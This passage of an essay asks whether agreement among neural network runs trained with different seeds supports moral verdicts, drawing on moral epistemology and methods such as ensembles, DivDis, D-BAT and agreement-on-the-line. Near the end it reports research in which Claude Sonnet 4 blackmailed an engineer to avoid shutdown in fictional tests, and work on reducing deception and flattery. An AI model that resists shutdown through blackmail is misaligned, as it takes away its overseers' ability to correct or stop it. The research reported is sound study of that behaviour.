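Not every discovery of this kind has that effect. In another of their examples, you learn that a mad scientist rolled a die, planning to put your brain in a vat unless it landed on six. It landed on six. You could easily have been wrong about having hands, but you still have good evidence that you have them. Similarly, a developer could keep trusting one BERT run that did well on HANS after learning that most other seeds do badly, because the labels are evidence about that run. No comparable labels exist for an unprecedented moral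 case.

### What a new seed leaves untested

Whether a belief is safe also depends on how the same method would answer similar questions. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine Jan, who uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime. Its last ten answers were all "prime", and all were correct. Then Jan learns that the machine had been stuck on "prime" the whole time. Those ten numbers are necessarily prime, and the stuck machine could not easily have given a different answer about them. But Jan's beliefs were still unsafe, because he could easily have typed in a number that wasn't prime and got the same answer.

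All the runs from a pipeline could have this problem. Suppose every run correctly condemns tormenting a digital mind that can suffer. If every run also condemns "tormenting" a program that the question describes as incapable of suffering, the runs may be responding to the word "torment" rather than to the suffering. Changing the seed wouldn't reveal this, because all the runs would agree on both cases, so a tester would have to change the question.

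It is also unclear what counts as the same method. If the method is training this exact architecture on this exact data, new seeds test it well. But if the method is training a language model on human writing, the nearby possibilities include other collections of text and other labellers, and a verdict that stays the same across every seed may change when the text or labellers do. Clarke-Doane and Baras acknowledge that no one has a settled account of when two methods count as the same, and they regard this as a problem for almost every theory of knowledge.

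Sensitivity has a more fundamental limitation when applied to basic moral truths that hold in every possible situation. Such truths could not have been false, so asking what a person would have believed if they were false has no ordinary meaning. On the standard logic of counterfactuals, every belief in a necessary truth is automatically sensitive. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) raises a related problem for safety, arguing that Pritchard's definition is still open to the objection that beliefs in necessary truths are safe too easily.

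Verdicts on particular acts are different, because an act could have had other features. If the digital mind had been unable to suffer, tormenting it might not have been wrong. A tester can check whether a model's verdict changes when the description does. But this is a contrastive test, and on moral questions such tests often have no agreed correct answers.

### The reliability challenge

Even a verdict that could not have been different might be true only by coincidence. Philosophers have long raised this worry about human beliefs. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, traces it to Hartry Field's principle that a belief loses its support if it would seem a huge coincidence for the belief to be correct. Field was concerned with mathematics, where it is puzzling how people's beliefs about numbers could match the facts, since numbers don't cause anything.

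In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street makes a similar argument against moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value. If its influence has nothing to do with moral truth, relying on it is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Realists could reply that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. That is a scientific explanation, and Street argues that a rival one is better, namely that people who felt they should help those who had helped them left more descendants because of how they behaved, whether or not the feeling was correct.

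The same argument can be made about a network's verdicts. We could explain why 100 runs condemn tormenting a digital mind by citing the texts, the labellers and the optimizer, without assuming that the torment is wrong. In Street's image, the runs are 100 boats that leave the same harbour in the same wind. If they all drift to one beach, we learn a lot about the wind, but not whether the beach is in Bermuda.

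Street argues that reflection cannot be relied on to correct evolution's influence on our values, because people can only test a value against their other values, which evolution also influenced. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. A model that reasons before it answers has the same problem, because the moral claims in its reasoning come from the same training as its verdict.

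Realists have tried to explain the match between moral belief and moral truth without supposing that either causes the other. *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (Enoch, 2010) proposes a kind of pre-established harmony, which relies on the assumption that survival is good (summarized in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2010). Evolution pushed people towards values that help them survive. If survival is good, those values will tend to be correct, even though moral truth played no part in selecting them.

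If the answers people approve of tend to be morally right, training a model to give such answers will tend to produce correct verdicts. But people approved answers about familiar cases, and the match between approval and moral correctness may not extend to a case none of them considered.

### Does only instability undermine a belief?

Clarke-Doane denies that we should give up a belief just because the explanation of why we hold it doesn't appeal to its truth. He and Baras defend Modal Security: evidence that doesn't count directly against a belief can undermine it only by giving a reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. An evolutionary explanation gives no such reason. If anything, it suggests that people were bound to hold their basic moral beliefs, and a true belief is safe if people were bound to hold it and it could not have been false.

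On this view, seed tests provide the right kind of evidence. A split between runs is a reason to doubt that a verdict is safe. If all runs agree because they share training data, that explanation does not by itself undermine the verdict.

But Modal Security protects only beliefs that already have some justification. Clarke-Doane and Baras mean it for beliefs such as that slavery is wrong. Someone who has no view of their own about an unprecedented case, and hears that 100 runs agree, may have no justified belief to protect. The principle then removes an objection to trusting the verdict but doesn't give them a reason to trust it.

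Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, argue that the principle fails even for human convictions. Suppose Dan believes that promises create obligations. To show that his belief is safe, he has to assume that promises create obligations in all nearby possible worlds, which is itself a moral belief. If the evolutionary argument undermines his moral beliefs, it also undermines his grounds for thinking them safe ("defeat trickles up"). Korman and Locke accept a weaker principle, that an argument undermines a belief only if it leaves the person unjustified in thinking the belief secure, but this doesn't block the evolutionary argument.

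In earlier work, Korman and Locke argued that a belief, however stable, loses its justification when the person learns that no suitable explanation connects it with the truth. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that such a connection usually matters only because it makes beliefs reliable. They point out that every explanation implies every truth of logic. So if someone accepts a logical truth because an authority flipped a coin, the explanation of their belief implies that it is true, but the belief is still unsafe.

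On either view, agreement between runs can't settle whether a verdict is true. If Clarke-Doane is right, agreement rules out one possible reason for doubt. But if Korman and Locke are right, even the claim that the verdict is safe depends on moral assumptions that the runs can't support.

### What agreement is worth on different views of morality

Non-naturalist realists believe that moral truths are independent of everyone's attitudes and have no effects in the physical world. If they are right, no moral fact helped to cause the training data. Agreement between runs then shows only that a verdict is safe if true. To argue that the verdict is likely to be true, a non-naturalist also needs an explanation like Enoch's, extended to the new case.

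Naturalists have more reason for optimism because they identify moral facts with facts about the natural world, such as what makes lives go well. Such facts have effects, and people who suffer from cruelty write about it. The training data could therefore carry information about wrongness, much as photographs carry information about the objects in them. Agreement between runs would then be ordinary evidence, and a naturalist could try to test its reliability by measuring, for example, how policies affect people's lives. The runs could still share errors, as BERT's did.

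Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, or on principles people would accept under suitable conditions. Street takes her argument as a reason to abandon realism for the first of these views. If she is right, a record of people's attitudes is evidence about moral truth, and 100 runs trained on that record may show what those attitudes imply.

However, agreement among the runs doesn't make the verdict true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a constructed moral fact can serve as the correct answer in a jury theorem only if it exists before the vote. People's present attitudes may not settle how to treat digital minds. If they don't, the runs would agree because of something else they share, such as a bias toward simple functions, and a constructivist has no reason to defer to that.

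Expressivists think that moral judgments express attitudes or plans and don't primarily describe facts. When an expressivist calls a verdict right, they are endorsing it. They can infer from agreement between runs that the pipeline reliably produces a certain response, but they still have to decide whether to share it. They can consistently say that all 100 runs are mistaken, since saying so expresses their own opposition to the verdict. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, reaches a related conclusion without denying that there are moral facts. He argues that knowing, as a matter of fact, what one ought to do doesn't settle what to do.

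### Is agreement at least some evidence?

The strongest argument for trusting agreement applies when runs follow different rules. Suppose we know from other questions that some runs follow rule A, which protects anything that can suffer, and others follow rule B, which protects only living organisms that can suffer. Biologists then discover an unknown kind of deep-sea animal that can suffer, and every run gives the verdict that tormenting it for fun is wrong. This verdict is correct if either rule is, so nobody has to decide between the rules to accept it. More generally, a unanimous verdict is right as long as at least one run follows the correct rule.

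This is a good argument, and it implies that agreement between runs with different rules is stronger evidence than agreement between near-copies. But it works only if at least one run has learned the correct rule, and features that all the runs share can keep every run from learning it, as probably happened with the passive sentences. In an unprecedented moral case, the deciding consideration may be one that hardly anyone has written about, and then every run could miss it.

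We can describe the strength of the evidence with Bayes' rule. Agreement changes the odds that a verdict is right by the factor

P(all runs agree on it | it is right) / P(all runs agree on it | it is wrong).

We can estimate this factor for the familiar MNLI sentences. The odds that a single run's answer matched the label were about 5 to 1. On pairs that all the runs got right or all got wrong, the odds were about 12 to 1. The agreement of 99 other runs therefore multiplied the odds by only about 2.4, or slightly more if the runs gave different wrong answers on some of the 526 pairs. For passive sentences the factor was below one, so agreement was evidence against the answer.

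A developer could estimate the factor for familiar moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees. A factor well above one would be some reason to trust a unanimous verdict on a new case more than a split one. How much more depends on whether the new case resembles the familiar ones in the ways that affect shared errors, and nobody can check that by counting how many runs agree.

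## What can reveal or reduce dependence on the seed?

Training a network several times and comparing the answers shows where the seed matters, as long as the runs differ enough. Researchers can also train networks to disagree, which uncovers rival rules that ordinary repetition misses. Better training data can remove a disagreement, but often only because someone has already decided the answer. Researchers have tested nearly all of these methods on tasks with known answers, and several need those answers to work.

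### Several runs as a warning system

An ensemble is a group of networks whose answers a developer combines, usually by averaging their probabilities. The average depends less on chance than a single run's answer does, and disagreement among the networks on an input is a reason not to rely on one run alone for that input.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, used ensembles to decide which answers a person should check. In one experiment, they fine-tuned BERT to recognise whether two sentences mean the same, and kept 100 runs with error rates within three percentage points of the best. Their score for an input x is

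c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − average of |f_k(x) − f_k(v)|.

Here f_k(x) is the probability of "same meaning" according to run k, f̄(x) is the average over the runs, and v is a slightly altered copy of the input. Suppose five runs give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. The average is 0.7, which is 0.2 from an even split. If small alterations change each run's probability by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. Inputs that score below a chosen threshold go to a reviewer.

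About 40% of the wrong answers went unreviewed with a single run, about 25% with ensembles of three, and about 15% with all 100 runs. Most of the improvement came by the tenth run. This takes a lot of reviewing, however. Banerjee and colleagues allowed the share of reviewed inputs to exceed the ensemble's error rate by up to 15 percentage points, which here means up to a third of all sentence pairs. Errors that all the runs share can still go unreviewed.

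The sentences in that experiment came from the same source as the training data, but on unfamiliar inputs an ensemble can be confident without good reason. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained ensembles of four image classifiers on five categories of object, then showed them photographs from a different collection. The ensembles often gave one of the five categories a probability above 90%.

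Repeated training is also expensive. If one run in ten learns a rival rule, a developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Suppose fine-tuning costs a hundredth as much as pretraining. Fine-tuning one pretrained model 29 times would then raise the total cost by 28%, while repeating the pretraining as well would multiply it by 29. The cheaper option leaves the pretraining seed fixed, although that seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed in the experiments on reward models and refusals. Testing small models could also mislead, since six-layer grammar networks split between two rules and three-layer ones did not. If a developer wants the warnings after release, every model in the ensemble has to process every question.

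### Training networks to disagree

New seeds reveal only the rules that training tends to find. If networks strongly prefer an easy rule, 100 runs may all learn it, and an equally well-fitting rival will never appear. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method called DivDis that searches for such rivals. They explain it with pictures of cows and camels:

1. Collect labelled images in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and unlabelled images that include other combinations, such as cows on sand.
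2. Train one network with two output layers, called heads, so that both heads label the training images correctly.
3. During the same training, penalise the heads if their answers on the unlabelled images are statistically related. One head can then come to classify by the animal and the other by the background.
4. Find the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets more of these right.

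The penalty in step 3 is the mutual information between the two heads' answers a and b,

I = Σ p(a, b) log[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))].

Suppose each head labels half of the unlabelled images "cow". Then I is log 2, or about 0.69, whether the heads always agree or always give opposite labels, because in both cases one head's label determines the other's. I is zero only if the labels are independent. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because a head that reverses the other's labels would be using the same feature. A further term in the loss keeps a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label.

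In one test, all the waterbirds in the training images appeared against water and all the landbirds against land. The researchers measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a network handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using a person's labels to choose between the two ordinary networks raised the result only to 36.0%, presumably because both relied on the background. On photographs of celebrities, however, DivDis reached only 55.0% for the worst group, while a method designed for weaker correlations reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with group labels.

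D-BAT, the method in *Agree to Disagree*, trains the networks one after the other. The first learns in the usual way. The second has to fit the same labelled data, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. If p1 and p2 are the two networks' probabilities for "cow", the penalty is

−log[p1(1 − p2) + (1 − p1)p2].

When the first network outputs 0.9, the penalty is about 1.71 if the second also outputs 0.9, and about 0.20 if it outputs 0.1. Pagliardini and colleagues analysed a simple case where colour and shape predict the label equally well. They proved that if the first network uses only colour, the second will use only shape. The proof requires unlabelled inputs that combine colours and shapes in new ways.

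They tested this on images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour during training and a random colour in the test. An ordinary network scored 12.3%, barely better than guessing, while the better of two D-BAT networks scored 90.2%. On images of tissue from hospitals that had supplied no training data, D-BAT raised accuracy at detecting cancer from 80.3% to 93.1%. On pictures of household and office objects, D-BAT made almost no difference.

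Both papers concern image and text classification, but the procedure also suits the earlier example of a digital mind that can suffer. The labelled data would be verdicts about dogs, grass and stones, and the unlabelled inputs would be questions about digital minds. One head might follow rule A and the other rule B, which protects only living organisms. The developer would learn before release that the data don't settle the question, and could ask people about it.

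This only works if someone thinks of digital minds in time to include them. Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that D-BAT fails when distinguishing the unlabelled inputs from the training data is easier than learning a different feature. If all the new questions mention computers, the second network could reverse its verdict whenever a computer appears, without learning a different moral rule. Training a network to disagree shows that the data permit two verdicts, but not that ordinary training would ever produce both. To find out how often it does, a developer still has to train with many seeds.

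### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement between networks can sometimes show how accurate they are on new inputs that nobody has labelled. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 collections of unfamiliar data. On many of them, a network's accuracy on familiar inputs predicted its accuracy on new ones along a straight line:

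Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new inputs) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar inputs) + b.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, which makes the relation straighter. Baek and colleagues found that whenever this line exists, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also lie on a line, with nearly the same a and b. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a developer can estimate a and b from agreement and use them to predict accuracy.

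For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line has a = 0.870 and b = −0.239, so a network with 90% accuracy on clear photographs should score about 81% in fog. The line fitted to the true labels gives 80%. Where the pattern held, the predictions were within two percentage points of the true error rate on average.

| New inputs | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
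|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in artificial fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife camera images | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

R² measures how closely the points follow a line, with 1 for a perfect fit. In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely, so a developer could tell from the agreement rates alone that the estimate was unreliable. But the match between the two lines has only been observed, not proven in general. It also seems specific to neural networks, since other kinds of classifier didn't show it.

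The method needs networks whose mistakes differ. Accuracy usually falls on new inputs, so agreement must fall too for the lines to match. If the networks all make the same mistakes, agreement stays high and the estimate is too optimistic. Saxena, Kim and colleagues, in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, found this problem in fine-tuned models, which share their pretrained weights. When the runs started with different random output layers, the estimates for degraded photographs were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy. When the runs differed only in the order of the training examples, the average error was 37%, because the runs agreed too much on the new images. A developer using this method should therefore vary the starting weights of the output layer, and needs at least three runs.

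This is a serious weakness for moral verdicts, because runs that share a prejudice will agree on new cases and the method will count their agreement as accuracy. Baek and colleagues could check their estimates against accepted labels, but unprecedented moral cases have none. Even a good estimate would only give an average over many cases and wouldn't show which verdicts were wrong.

### Making equally accurate models agree

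Instead of using disagreement as a warning, a developer can try to remove it. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, developed three ways to do this:

- Pairwise reconciliation takes the two models that disagree most and finds labelled examples on which one gives consistently higher probabilities than the other. It shifts the less accurate model's predictions towards the labels and the average of all the models, and keeps the change only if accuracy on those examples improves.
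- Local patching corrects a model that is consistently too high or too low on labelled examples similar to the new one.
- Outlier correction changes labels that strongly contradict the models' average prediction.

They tested these methods on 25 models of several types, using tables about people's income, reoffending, travel time and changes of address. Pairwise reconciliation reduced the rate of disagreement by 91 to almost 100%, and accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6%. But predictions came only 1 to 5% closer to the actual outcomes of similar people. Haghighat and colleagues explain that reconciliation doesn't correct a bias that all the models share.

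An unprecedented moral case has no similar labelled examples, so any correction would have to come from familiar cases, where the right verdict may depend on other features. Outlier correction could even make matters worse, since the few verdicts condemning slavery in a data set from a society that accepted it would look like labelling mistakes. Once a developer has made the models agree, their agreement is no longer evidence even that the original verdict was stable.

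### Changing the training data

The two-weight model from earlier shows how an added example can remove dependence on the seed. Its training data determined only that w1 + w2 = 1. Suppose we add the irregular lesion with little ink, (1, −1), whose correct output is 1. The weights must then also satisfy w1 − w2 = 1. The only solution is (1, 0), and every run reaches it, whatever its starting weights.

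Larger networks need more than one such example. Lee and colleagues trained networks to identify the vehicle in images where a car always appeared with a zero and a truck with a one. When the test images mixed the pairs, ordinary training did no better than guessing, while DivDis scored over 75%. As they added mixed pairs to the training data, the gap between the methods closed. In the waterbird test, DivDis with four labels for the new images did better than ordinary training with 128 added examples.

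More varied data can have the same effect even when no one has identified the confused features. For example, a model exposed to English, French and German tags also followed a Spanish one. But moderate variety made some small grammar networks less predictable, so developers can't assume that adding variety always helps.

In the moral example, the added case would involve a digital mind and be labeled "wrong" or "permissible". Enough such examples would probably make the runs agree, but on a verdict the developer chose. Teaching models reasons may work better, because a reason can apply to cases nobody listed.

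In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It misbehaved in 22% of trials. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%.

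Examples less similar to the test worked even better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on them cut misbehaviour to about 1%, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text as the scenarios needed for the same result. This depended heavily on the quality of the answers, and the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of automated audits than models trained on scenarios close to the test.

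Kutasov and colleagues compare sets of training data and report no repeats with a different seed. Their results still limit how much seeds can matter on this test, because two runs that each misbehave in at most 1% of trials can differ in at most 2%. That argument depends on knowing which behaviour is wrong, so it doesn't rule out two runs that both refuse to blackmail anyone but give opposite verdicts on the digital mind.

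In OpenAI's study of alignment midtraining, documents about good or bad AI behaviour made little difference to realistic tests. The study also measured how the effect weakened as test questions became less like the documents. It trained one model on 230,000 documents about good behaviour, another on 230,000 about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. After training in reasoning, the three models still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The differences were smaller on questions based on a textbook. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

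Each condition had only one run, so the seed may account for some of the smaller differences, including that surprising one. The overall pattern is more convincing because it appears across many tests. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, since the training differed. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution, then trained for harmless behaviour, and the benefits lasted. OpenAI left out safety training and used mostly mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

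More recent evidence is also mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an assessment in a post about research plans, not an experiment with repeated seeds. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These tests measure known kinds of bad behaviour, so a method can do well on them and still leave the verdict on an unusual case to chance.

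### When runs split on a moral case

Suppose a developer trains a model 100 times with different seeds and tests each run on whether it is permissible to torment the digital mind for fun. Thirty runs output "wrong" and 70 output "permissible". The developer can ask people, have the model abstain, weigh the two verdicts, or use a stress test to choose a run. These options help only when the runs disagree, so none would detect an error that all the runs share.

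A model that abstains sets out the considerations on both sides without giving a verdict. This is honest about the disagreement between runs, and it's reasonable when a user wants advice and has time to think. It works less well for an AI agent that has to act, because doing nothing also affects the digital mind. The developer also has to build abstention in, because the released run may answer confidently and contain no sign that other runs disagreed.

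If the developer asks people, the decision is made by someone who can explain it and be challenged on it. The developer can use disagreement between runs to choose which questions to ask. One good question is whether suffering matters in something that isn't alive, because the answer applies to many cases. However, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a reviewer always gives the correct label, and reviewers may be as divided as the runs on an unprecedented moral case. A majority vote among them would determine what the model does without showing that it is right.

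The third option borrows from the philosophy of moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when one doesn't know which moral view is correct. A common proposal is to weigh each view by its probability and by how much is at stake if it is true. Let p be the probability that the torment is wrong. Suppose that allowing it would then be a moral loss of 20, and that forbidding it needlessly would be a loss of 1. Forbidding it has the lower expected loss when

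20p > 1 − p,

which holds for any p above 1/21, or about 5%. If the developer takes p to be 30%, the model should reject the torment even though most runs permit it.

But the share of runs that give a verdict isn't the probability that the verdict is right. In the larger experiment with multiplication tables, networks strongly favoured one of two groups that fitted the examples equally well. Such a preference reflects which rule is easier for the networks to learn. Changing the optimizer or the weight decay could raise the number of runs that give a verdict from 30 to 60 without adding any moral argument. A rule that no run learned would get no weight, however good the case for it. The developer also has to decide how large the losses are, and moral views may not share a scale for comparing them. The calculation is useful as a reminder that a minority of runs may be detecting a serious wrong,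 but people have to base the probabilities on moral reasons.

Choosing a run by stress test works for the HANS sentences because they have known answers. For the digital mind, the developer would already need to know the right verdict to score the runs. Tests with less contested answers can still eliminate unreliable runs, such as one whose verdict changes when the digital mind gets a different name, or one that condemns "tormenting" a program that can't suffer. But a run that follows rule A and a run that follows rule B could both pass these tests and still disagree about the digital mind.
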